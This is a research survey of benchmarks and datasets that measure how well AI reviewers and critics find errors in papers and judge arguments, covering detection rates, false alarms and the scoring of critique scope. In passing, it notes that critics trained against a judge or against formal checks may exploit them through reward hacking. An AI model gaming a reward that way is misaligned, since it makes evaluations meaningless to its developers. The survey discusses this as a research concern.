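The most thorough study is *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a Cambridge-led project by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026). It uses 15 preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. An AI made three altered copies of each paper. Nearly every copy contained four errors, one each in the citations, the numbers, the mathematics and the general text, for a total of 357. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. One paper reported a speedup of about 200 times, from 13 hours to 4 minutes, and the altered copy changed the 4 minutes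 to 6, which would be a speedup of only 130 times. Twelve systems reviewed the altered copies and a clean copy of each paper.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors in papers from ICML, a machine-learning conference. For each error, an AI rewrote part of a paper so that one of its main claims no longer held. To keep the test hard, they gave the altered paper back to the model that had written the error and discarded any error it could find. This and other filters removed most of the errors that GPT-5 had written.

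For the SPECS benchmark, Biswas and colleagues made 783 changes to papers from the previous AAAI conference. The changes affect a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness or significance, which gives the benchmark its name. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models found the first batch too easily, so Litvak also deleted important information from the papers.

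#### What counts as a detection

The benchmarks differ in what a reviewer has to do to get credit.

| Benchmark | Reviewer's output | When the error counts as found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAWS | Up to ten quoted passages | A passage closely matches the affected text, or an AI judge says it corresponds | Not measured |
| SPECS | A full review | An AI judge finds that the review explicitly identifies the error | Not measured |
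| Psychology papers | Any number of findings | An AI judge finds a precise match with the planted error | Not measured |
| Cambridge-led benchmark | A full review | Most of three AI judges say so, with a further check of doubtful cases | Measured on clean copies |

Suppose a reviewer quotes the altered sentence about the speedup but objects that the comparison should have used a faster computer. FLAWS would count this as a detection, because it scores only the quoted passage. The other three benchmarks should count it as a miss. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the two ways of scoring could give very different results, since their AI reviewers matched human reviewers on what to criticize far more often than on the criticism itself.

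FLAWS limits the number and length of the passages a reviewer can quote, so a reviewer can't succeed by quoting everything. The psychology benchmark has no such limit. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning produced 704 findings on the benchmark's ten papers, about 70 per paper, and these included 66 of the 100 planted errors. Litvak did not check whether the other findings were right, so a high score might come from careful reading or from objecting to nearly everything.

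The AI judges seem fairly reliable at recognising a detection. In FLAWS, the automatic score agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases. Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check every decision about one paper without seeing the judges' verdicts. The person and the judges agreed in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the judges had counted a detection that the person rejected, so the reported detection rates may be slightly too high.

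None of these scores penalises a reviewer more for praising or approving an altered passage than for overlooking it. The AAAI reviews listed strengths as well as weaknesses, so a review could call a faulty experiment a strength and lose no more than one that never mentioned it.

#### How many errors reviewers found

On FLAWS, GPT-5, the best of five models, found 39.1 percent of the errors when it could quote ten passages and 9.0 percent when it could quote only one. On SPECS, the AAAI review system found 63.9 percent, while the same kind of model with a single prompt found 42.9 percent. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors in the psychology papers. In the Cambridge-led benchmark, the best systems found 70.6 percent of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1 percent in machine learning.

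These figures should not be ranked against one another, because FLAWS tested models from 2025 on errors deliberately selected for difficulty. The best scores are all well above the three in nine errors that BMJ reviewers found, but the errors were different, and nobody sent the altered papers in the new benchmarks to human reviewers.

Different systems often found different errors. Together, all the systems Litvak tested found 93 of the 100, 22 more than the best one alone. But combining reviews would also combine their false alarms, which the psychology benchmark did not count.

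The SPECS results show that a reviewer can find an error and then leave it out of the review. The AAAI system examined each paper in five stages, one for each type of fault, and then combined the results into a single review. The significance stage identified 53.3 percent of the errors in its category, but the final review mentioned only 44.8 percent. Judging the system by its final review alone would therefore underestimate how many of these errors it can find.

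Zubeldia and colleagues found that looking up the evidence helped most when the model lacked prior knowledge of the subject. Their own reviewer, Skepthical, downloads cited papers and checks whether they support what the manuscript says about them. In astrophysics, it found 46.7 percent of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7 percent. The coding agent Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical had no such advantage, apparently because the other models had more prior knowledge of the literature.

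One of these citation errors changed the scope of a claim. A paper said that neutrino searches could provide competitive constraints on dark matter "for several leptonic channels". The altered copy left out that phrase, so it extended the cited result to every channel. A reviewer who has read the cited paper can object to the missing condition alone and quote that paper as evidence.

#### False alarms on clean papers

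Real preprints contain errors, so an objection to a clean copy may be correct. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore checked each objection with computer algebra, short programs or AI judges, depending on its type. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the objections were clearly false. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30 percent of them were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

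These rates are less certain than the detection rates. The AI judges that assessed general objections disagreed with one another fairly often, and no person checked their verdicts. The rates also leave out objections the judges considered ambiguous.

The wording of the prompt affected both detections and false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues compared three prompts: a one-sentence request for a referee report, a 471-word prompt that listed the types of error to look for, and nearly 6,000 words of instructions on how to check for them. The table gives the results for astrophysics, with the detection rate first and the false-alarm rate second.

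| Model | One sentence | List of error types | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% / 8.7% | 68.9% / 17.1% | 61.3% / 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% / 1.0% | 52.5% / 19.3% | 53.3% / 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% / 7.0% | 20.9% / 27.3% | 37.3% / 5.6% |

The list helped every model find more errors, but it also made a larger share of their objections false. With the full instructions, the false-alarm rates were low again, and two of the three models kept all of their gains. In machine learning, however, the full instructions led to about as many false alarms as the list did, so longer instructions don't reliably fix the problem.

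#### Why two small reviewers found almost nothing

Two of the twelve systems were small models trained for reviewing. One, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 reviews submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS. The other was a 14-billion-parameter detector from the PaperAudit-Bench project. Each found less than 3 percent of the errors in either field and less than 5 percent of the blatant ones. They also had the highest false-alarm rates.

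Unfamiliar subject matter cannot explain this, because they did just as badly on machine-learning papers, the kind they were trained on. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test other causes, but OpenReviewer's training data is a plausible one. If most reviewers overlook most errors, as in the BMJ trials, then many of the reviews it was trained to imitate will not mention faulty equations, and it can learn to sound like a reviewer without checking calculations.

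Size probably also matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The critics trained by Fan and colleagues and by Rahman, Kim and colleagues had only 4 billion parameters, but they were good at locating errors after training that rewarded correct judgments. They worked on material other than scientific papers, so the comparison is only suggestive. Imitation is also a weaker explanation for the PaperAudit detector, because its developers designed it to find errors. Testing both models before and after their specialized training would show whether that training helped or hurt.

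### Faults with no sentence to point at

In the psychology papers, all seven errors that no system found were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the details of the study's preregistration (a plan filed before the data are collected) and a statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried several analyses and published only the one that worked.

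A reviewer has to know what a paper should have contained to notice a deletion. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models struggled to say what was missing from a shortened document even when they could also see the original. A checklist of what papers in the field should include might make the task easier, because the reviewer could search for each item.

AI reviewers sometimes say that something is missing from a paper when it is there. In Kim and colleagues' study, 37 of the scientists' comments were about this mistake. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, which tend to underestimate fine particles there. One of the scientists replied that lines 489 to 496 of the paper described such a correction. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers lose information when they have to summarise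 long papers and supplements to fit them into memory.

A reviewer cannot quote a missing sentence, but it can still limit an objection about one. Suppose a paper does not explain how it calculated its main outcome. A useful objection would say:

- where the reviewer looked, such as the main text, the supplement and the code;
- which results depend on the missing explanation;
- which parts of the paper do not depend on it.

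If a reviewer objects that an explanation is missing, but it is in an appendix the reviewer did not open, the author can answer by giving the page number. Like the obscurity claims in Marro and colleagues' study, this objection is not a claim that anything is false.

A paper can also be faulty because its study design is weak, even if none of its sentences is false. Suppose that people who chose to take a memory course later scored higher on a test than people who did not, and the authors conclude that the course improved memory. Every number may be right, but people with better memories may have been more likely to enrol. The reviewer can object to the conclusion (an undercutting objection, in Pollock's terms) and say how much of it still holds. The study supports the claim that those who took the course scored higher, but not that the course was the reason.

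Narrow objections about lack of novelty are harder to make, because they depend on work outside the paper. In written comments on the AAAI pilot, the most common complaint was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. "This is not novel" is close to a blanket verdict. A reviewer could make it narrower by naming the earlier work and identifying which of the paper's contributions it already contains and which still appear to be new. The date of the earlier work matters too, since several scientists in Kim and colleagues' study complained that the AI had cited evidence published after the manuscript.

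Sometimes the reviewer thinks a correct result is unimportant. No quotation or earlier paper can settle whether it matters, and experts often disagree. The reviewer can still say that it disputes only the result's importance, so that an editor does not mistake a matter of judgment for an error.

### Connecting an objection to a claim

Two datasets deal more directly with what an objection is about and whether it has a factual basis. *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), by Ou, Walden and colleagues, collects weaknesses from reviews of NeurIPS submissions. Machine learning experts linked each weakness to the claims in the paper that it disputed, and labelled whether it was valid, how objective it was and what type of problem it described.

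In the dataset's tasks, models find the claims that a weakness disputes, predict the experts' labels, rewrite the weakness to make it more specific, and check the paper's claims themselves. Models at the time predicted the labels reasonably well but did worse than experts on the other tasks. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The annotations are still useful because they can be used to test the target of an objection separately from its validity. A reviewer may be right that an experiment is too small but wrong about which of the paper's conclusions depend on it.

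*ReviewScore* (2025), by Ryu, Jang and colleagues, looks for misinformed review points. A claimed weakness is misinformed if it relies on a false premise, and a question is misinformed if the paper under review already answers it. In the human-written reviews they studied, 15.2 percent of the weaknesses and 26.4 percent of the questions were misinformed.

To check a weakness, their method writes out its premises, including those the reviewer left unstated, and compares each one with the paper. The objection to the air-pollution study could be divided like this:

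1. Climate models underestimate fine particles in China.
2. The paper does not correct for this.
3. Without a correction, the paper's projections may be too low.

The first and third premises are reasonable, but the second is false, so the objection fails. Someone giving the whole comment a single rating could easily miss the false premise, because most of the comment is right. Ryu and colleagues found that models' judgments matched those of human experts more closely for separate premises than for whole weaknesses, though the agreement was still only moderate.

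This method is less suited to objections that exaggerate. In the CERN example, everything GPT-5.2 said about the missing details was true, but it wrongly assumed, without saying so, that a physics paper ought to publish them. A checker would have to state that assumption and know enough about particle physics to reject it.

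## Objections to philosophical and policy arguments

A critic of a philosophical or policy argument has less information to work with than a reviewer of a proof or a program. There is no answer key for whether people have free will or how a state should allocate housing. The argument is usually written in ordinary paragraphs instead of numbered steps, so the critic has to work out the steps. Some premises are also unstated. The CERN objection, for example, depends on the assumption that physicists ought to publish certain details.

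In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) use "conceptual" for philosophical and policy questions that nobody can settle by looking up the answer or applying an accepted method, but on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments. They therefore rate objections and leave the conclusions open. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most total welfare, and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amounts of welfare are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that Bob's point is sensible if Alice ignored infinite cases, and almost irrelevant if she had excluded them.

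The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions. Each position is a text that states or argues for a claim, on topics such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Models wrote about half the critiques, and the researchers often chose critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed. Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and five other people rated smaller shares. A short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate.

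### The seven ratings

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a reader can pin down its meaning after some effort |
| Dead weight | How much of it makes no argument, clarifies nothing and gives no relevant information |
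| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one issue |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

A critique's centrality depends on how the position's claims support its conclusion. Suppose that, according to the position, *X* and *Y* each have an independent 50 percent chance of being true, and *Z* follows from either. *Z* then has a 75 percent chance of being true. If *X* is false, that chance falls by a third, to 50 percent, so a critique of *X* alone has a centrality of about 1/3.

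A critique that misstates the position it attacks loses centrality rather than strength. In one of the rubric's examples, the position is that a perfect memory makes AI agents potentially dangerous, and the critique describes a harmless agent that remembers a lot. This refutes the claim that such agents are always dangerous, so the critique's strength is fairly high. But the position is only that they might be dangerous, so the critique's centrality is very low.

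Under the rubric, a blanket verdict that says only that a position fails to justify its claims should generally get a strength of zero. Naming the unjustified claim helps little unless that claim is obviously doubtful or the critic gives a reason to doubt it. Appeals to authority, such as saying that most philosophers reject a view, add no strength.

The "single issue" score describes a critique but doesn't measure its quality. If an argument needs both *A* and *B*, a critique that refutes both scores 0 for single issue, but it damages the argument at least as much as one that refutes only *A*. If either *A* or *B* would be enough for the conclusion, a critic has to attack both, and this counts as a single issue under the rubric. A developer who rewarded critics for attacking as few claims as possible would penalise this second critique, even though it has to attack both claims to refute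 the argument.

#### Why strength and centrality are multiplied

Multiplying a critique's strength by its centrality gives an estimate of how much of the position it refutes. A product of 0.25 means that someone who found the position convincing should become 25 percent less confident in it. To get the overall score, raters start with this product and adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material.

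Cooper and colleagues multiply the scores for centrality and strength because raters often cannot tell which of the two should be low. Suppose a critic says that a voting system is bad because it fails an important test, and proves that it fails, but the test is not important. The critique is central but weak if its target is the system's overall merit, and strong but not central if its target is only the claim that the system passes the test.

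The ratings of a real critique show the same thing. The position is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because voters can be honest without thinking strategically. In the critique's counterexample, a voter likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If C has no chance and B might beat A, she should vote only for A, so she does have to think strategically. One rater gave the critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave it 0.35 overall. The modest score fits the critique's scope, because the position is also based on approval voting being simple and not splitting the vote between similar candidates.

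### A narrow objection to the wrong premise

Many philosophers hold that no set of purely factual premises can establish what someone ought to do. One position in the dataset offers a supposed counterexample to this is–ought gap:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The position is that both premises are factual, since the first describes a person's belief and the second describes whether her beliefs are true. Two of the critiques accept that the conclusion follows from the premises but dispute that one premise is purely factual. The first critique objects to premise 1, because it contains the word "ought", and the other objects to premise 2.

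Premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia thinks. Someone who believes that nobody has any moral obligations could accept it, just as someone standing in the sunshine can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes it is raining. For the argument to work, Premise 2 must imply that if Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie ought to marry Madeline, then he ought to. That makes Premise 2 a moral claim, even though it doesn't contain the word "ought".

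The table compares three experts' ratings of both critiques with Claude Opus 4's ratings of the first.

| | Attack on premise 1, experts | Attack on premise 1, Opus 4 | Attack on premise 2, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0–0.10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0–0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0.90–1 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1 |

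An objection can evidently be narrow, clear and fair about what it concedes, and still be wrong. The experts gave the two critiques nearly the same scores for everything except strength, correctness and the overall rating. A reward for naming one premise and conceding the rest would be about the same for both critiques.

The concession may even have made the mistaken critique look better to Opus 4, which wrote that granting the argument's validity showed an understanding of the position. Cooper and colleagues describe the model's judgment as one of its largest mistakes on the dataset, and as a typical failure in which a model reaches a conclusion without much thought. Giving models a few worked examples made them reason more carefully and prevented some of these mistakes.

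The experts, on the other hand, gave the critique little credit for conceding that the argument is valid. That concession is true, and every statement counts towards correctness under the rubric. Yet two of the three experts gave the critique 0 for correctness, and the third gave it 0.20.

### How far the experts agree

Cooper and colleagues compare two sets of ratings by averaging the differences between their scores, with half of the weight on the overall score. On 209 critiques, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's, the best model's at the time, differed by 0.208.

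Four to six people independently rated 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. Before the discussion, their ratings were on average 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average. Afterwards they were within 0.07 of it. We would expect people who talk for that long to converge somewhat, though the raters were told to change a score only for a reason about the argument itself. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was, which supports rating arguments separately from conclusions.

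Most large disagreements arose because raters read the texts differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Three remained after the discussion. One was over a critique of the claim that only active interference by others can make people less free, so poverty does not. According to the critique, it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four raters gave the critique overall scores between 0.35 and 0.78, depending partly on how convincing they found this comparison.

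Another case concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique's objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether the point was "priced in", meaning that anyone who made the proposal would already have considered it. In both cases, all four raters gave the critique 1 for centrality and for single issue, so they agreed on what it attacked but not on how much it weakened the argument.

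### How well models judge objections

Cooper and colleagues tested models by having them rank critiques of the same position. If a model reverses two critiques, its error is the difference between their human scores. Reversing the two is–ought critiques would give an error of about 1, while reversing two critiques scored 0.45 and 0.43 would give an error of 0.02. The average error was 0.173 for random ratings, 0.099 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.080 for GPT-5.

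Turning on a model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, did not typically help. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The prompt told models to think step by step in both modes, so this does not show that reasoning is useless. Cooper and colleagues suspect that training this reasoning on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, does not carry over to philosophy.

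A newer comparison did find that written reasoning helped. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8's error fell from 0.065 when it gave only a number to 0.050 when it reasoned first. The smaller Qwen 3.6-27B's error fell only from 0.108 to 0.100.

The dataset, now called LMCA, has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. According to Epoch AI, which tracks model performance, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, a perfect judge would score only about 85. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (August 2026) that the best models were still well below that ceiling but might come close to it in about a year. LMCA counts for 60 percent of their combined index, and the rest tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent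 and how well it reasons about decision theory. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the index with 73.6 out of an achievable 91 or so.

#### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the experts' ratings as a single digit and tested it on critiques of positions it had not trained on. Of 58 model-written critiques that the experts had rated at 0.1 or below, the untrained model scored 29 percent at 0.9 or higher, while the trained model scored none that high. The untrained model made this mistake with only 10 percent of equally poor critiques by people, so fluent or confident writing may have misled it. Some poor model-written critiques were chosen for the dataset because AI judges had overrated them, which may also contribute to the difference.

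A judge could learn to give low scores to anything that sounds model-written, because model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. The trained judge kept its advantage when the critiques were reworded, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Nobody in this project has yet used the judge to train a critic, and the researchers expect that a critic would find ways to exploit it. The judge also gives no reasons for its score. If it repeated Opus 4's mistake about premise 1, it would reward a critic in training for the wrong objection, and a developer would have no explanation to inspect.

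### Counterexamples to definitions

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case that it gets wrong. This is a narrow objection, and the case itself is the evidence for it. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a model repeatedly attack definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend" and "to lie", while another copy repaired them. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of Claude Opus 4.5's counterexamples.

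Some of the counterexamples were clearly good. The model challenged the definition of a game as an activity done for fun by describing a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing, and everyone accepted the case. But the human judges accepted only 32 percent of the counterexamples on average, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60 percent as a judge. One counterexample that Opus accepted described children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people replied that this is not a game, so the definition being challenged correctly excluded it.

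The people also disagreed with one another. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether a counterexample to a definition succeeds depends on whether readers share the critic's judgment about the case, so it can't be checked by division as a counterexample in arithmetic can.

In a longer test with three other models, 50 rounds of objections and repairs lengthened the average definition from 11 words to 95. Opus 4.5 judged that the definitions stopped becoming more accurate after the second round, and that the share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48 to 9 percent. The prompt asked for a counterexample every time, which encouraged a model to invent one when it could not find a good one. The other model then added a condition for a problem that did not exist.

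### Making unstated premises explicit

The successful critique of the is–ought argument worked out what premise 2 had to mean before attacking it. Philosophers call this argument reconstruction: writing an argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, including premises the author left out. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, automated it with a system called GAAR. It extends the method that the ReviewScore project used to divide criticisms of papers into premises, and works as follows:

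1. A model looks for fallacies in the argument, since these affect how it should be reconstructed.
2. The model lists the premises and the conclusion, and adds any unstated premises that the argument needs.
3. It translates the list into formal logic.
4. A program checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model tries again. If it does, the program removes premises that no proof of the conclusion uses.
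5. The model translates the result back into English.
6. A judge model checks whether the premises are accurate, complete and free of unnecessary material. If not, it sends comments back to the second stage.

The fourth stage tests validity, or whether true premises would guarantee the conclusion. The sixth tests faithfulness, or whether the list expresses what the author intended. Arguments with an error of logical form skip the validity check, because a valid version would hide the error.

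Most everyday arguments are not meant to guarantee their conclusions. GAAR makes them valid by adding a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". A critic making an undercutting objection, which would normally attack the link between evidence and conclusion, can then dispute that specific premise.

Ryu, Chu and colleagues used GAAR to build Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 reconstructed arguments from debate handbooks, websites, a newspaper column and language models. The arguments have about eight premises on average, and GPT-5.2 classified 41 percent of the premises as unstated. A critic that only quotes and disputes written sentences could not directly target these unstated premises.

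#### What training on reconstructions did

Ryu, Chu and colleagues trained two small models on Arguinas and then on each of seven critical-thinking tasks. The table compares these models with ones trained only on the task for the same total number of steps. The scores are percentages, but the measure varies by task, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | 4B model, task only | 4B model, Arguinas first | 8B model, task only | 8B model, Arguinas first |
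|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the quality of two arguments | 39.4 | 41.0 | 35.0 | 37.8 |
| Choose the more convincing argument | 92.4 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| Judge persuasiveness | 53.8 | 56.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Decide whether a conclusion goes beyond its premises | 52.0 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| Identify an unstated premise | 86.5 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| Judge a legal argument | 47.2 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 62.9 |
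| Answer questions about an argument's logic | 74.1 | 79.0 | 84.5 | 85.4 |

Every score rose, though several gains were tiny and the largest was on a test of only 98 legal arguments. The structure of the reconstructions seems to matter, because training on free-form analyses of arguments helped less. Results were more mixed for two models that already followed instructions and received no training on the tasks. One improved on five of the seven tasks but lost almost 4 points on legal arguments, while the other improved on six.

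In all of these tasks, the model chooses from given answers, so the experiment shows that reconstruction helps models judge arguments, but not that it helps them write better objections. Ryu, Chu and colleagues left fallacious arguments out of the training because including them lowered the scores. They attribute the drop to the tasks, which contain few fallacies. A critic has to deal with bad arguments more often, so leaving them out might not suit it.

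### When the reconstruction creates the fault

A reconstruction can also add a false premise that the author never held. In one of GAAR's published examples, the original argument is that society allows contraception, abortion likewise prevents a potential human being from developing, and so society should allow abortion too. GAAR's first attempt included two general rules, which together implied that if society allows one practice that prevents a potential human being from developing, it should allow any other such practice.

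A critic could refute this with the counterexample of sterilising people against their will, which has the same effect. That objection would be specific and easy to check, but it would refute only a rule that the system had written. GAAR's judge model flagged the rules because they would also cover celibacy. The second attempt contains only two claims: that contraception and abortion are alike in this respect, and that if they are, and society allows contraception, it should allow abortion.

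The new version is more faithful but harder to criticise, because its last premise does little more than restate the inference. It also leaves out the author's remark that the comparison is even closer for the morning-after pill. The program had removed that remark in the first attempt because the proof did not need it, but an author might reasonably complain that it was part of the case.

Ryu, Chu and colleagues found that 44 percent of the reconstructions produced by ReviewScore, the method GAAR builds on, contained premises that misrepresented the argument, including overly general ones. RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* reports that models sometimes stated a more general conclusion than the one in the reference reconstruction, though it does not necessarily count this as a failure of moral reasoning.

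Rewarding validity alone would not prevent this, since anyone can make an argument valid by adding a strong enough premise. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) describes a project that rewards models for valid reconstructions without irrelevant premises, and warns that rewards based on formal checks increase the risk of reward hacking. In one of its examples, the source text says that political groups called Super PACs are reshaping elections and giving their donors more power. The model answer concludes that organised moneyed interests are gaining power, and adds a premise that, in effect, the claim about Super PACs implies this conclusion. That premise is reasonable, but a formal check would also accept an unreasonable one.

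Cooper and colleagues' rubric offers some protection, since a critique should get a very low score if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position. A critic can meet this standard by saying which premises it has supplied and answering each plausible reading. For the argument about abortion, it could write: "I do not dispute that society allows contraception. If you mean society should allow every practice with the same effect, forced sterilisation is a counterexample. If you mean only that contraception and abortion have the same effect, you still need to explain why no other difference between them matters."

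## Measuring the scope of an objection

A critic that writes "I do not dispute that society allows contraception" has made a claim that could be wrong. Most published scores would not reflect this mistake, because they measure whether a critic reaches the right verdict, locates the flaw or makes correct criticisms.

### What existing scores capture

The simplest scores use only the verdict. *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) had 17 models judge answers to questions from 15 datasets and measured how well they recognised the wrong ones. Given worked examples, GPT-4 scored 86, compared with 51 for random guessing.

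ProcessBench's score also requires the reviewer to locate the error correctly. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) divides failures on flawed solutions into accepting the whole solution and naming the wrong step. A reviewer that names a step after the error also implicitly accepts the faulty step, but neither score counts these cases separately.

Some researchers count false approvals, but for whole answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) covers models that check their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a checking error were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so the models erred mostly by approving wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues also counted critics' approvals of wrong solutions separately from objections to correct ones.

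False approvals of particular passages are easy to find in written reviews but hard to count. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a codebase. People had raised 1,912 concerns in their reviews, and the best of three AI reviewers raised 3.9 percent of them. In one case, a person objected that a file referred to a folder that did not exist, while the AI reviewer listed "Correct folder structure" among the file's good points. The scoring rule gave no credit for praise, but it penalized praise no more than silence. Yang and colleagues verified this and two other harmful reviews by hand and present them as illustrations rather than as a rate.

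*Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) comes closer to measuring scope by counting how many of a review's criticisms contain a qualifier, such as a condition or an expression of doubt. The count shows how often a reviewer limited its claims, but not whether those limits were correct.

### MetaCritique

Scoring every statement in a critique gets closer still. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, introduced MetaCritique, which works as follows:

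1. GPT-4 writes its own answer to a question and its own critique of the answer under review. These serve as references.
2. GPT-4 splits the reference critique and the critique being scored into atomic information units, the smallest statements that make sense alone.
3. GPT-4 decides whether each unit of the scored critique is true, and whether that critique states or implies each unit of the reference.

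Precision is the share of the critique's units that are true. Recall is the share of the reference's units that the critique covers, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two.

A statement such as "step 2 is correct" fits the definition of a unit, so MetaCritique can penalise a critique that wrongly clears a step, but it applies the same penalty as for any other false statement. A critique with eight true statements and one false one has a precision of 89 percent, whether the false statement approves a fatal error or misreports a minor detail.

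Sun and colleagues tested MetaCritique on critiques of 100 flawed answers. GPT-4 judged individual units correctly 85 to 89 percent of the time, about as often as a person did. For model-written critiques, MetaCritique's final scores correlated at 0.89 with scores based on human judgments, compared with 0.39 when GPT-4 rated each critique from 1 to 7. The comparison is biased in favour of MetaCritique because the human judges worked from the same units and references that GPT-4 had produced.

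The method can also undervalue short critiques. Human critiques had the highest precision of the five sources compared, at 83 percent, but ranked fourth overall because their recall was only 61 percent. They contained 3.3 units on average, while the references contained 7.0. A critic that makes one accurate, narrow objection would also have low recall if the reference included several lesser points.

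#### What followed

Later projects still count small units but compare them against a different standard. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses human critiques as the reference and defines precision as the share of a model's points that match a human point. A correct criticism that no person made therefore lowers precision, which could happen often with strong critics. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) includes a case study in which many of the best models' supposedly false objections identified critical errors that the annotators had missed.

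In their work on EnGRICH, Li and colleagues tell a model to keep stated strengths, vague praise and qualifications when it splits a critique into claims. An approval can therefore still be checked, although they extract the claims to match them with human critiques. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), which measures how similar peer reviews have become, tells its model to skip praise, so any approvals are left out of the count.

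*RealCritic* (2025) adds a test of consistency. For example, it classes a critique as low quality if the critique confirms that every step of a solution is right but then calls the solution wrong. A reader can spot this kind of contradiction without an answer key, but a consistent critique can still approve an incorrect step.

### Three labels for every step

None of these scores shows how often a critic says that it checked a step and found it sound when the step is faulty. The measure proposed here is a new construction. It combines parts that other researchers have published, but nobody has tested the combination. The critic gives every step one of three labels:

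- **Disputed:** the critic says that the step is false or does not follow.
- **Checked and accepted:** the critic says that it examined the step and found no fault.
- **Not checked:** the critic takes no position on the step.

The closest published work is *InfoAgent* (2026), a system that makes infographics and checks them against a list of requirements. Each check returns PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN, along with a witness. *InfoAgent* reports an error rate for the PASS and FAIL decisions only, and separately reports coverage, the share of checks that received either label. Of 200 finished infographics, 77 failed an external assessment, and the system had passed 9 of those 77 (12 percent). This rate of wrongly passed work is again measured on whole products.

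Critics need separate labels for disputed and unchecked steps because approval can be missing for either reason. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a system that either certifies an answer or declines to. In one diagnostic run, 67 of the 88 completed attempts ended before any judge had seen a proof, so those outcomes were not objections.

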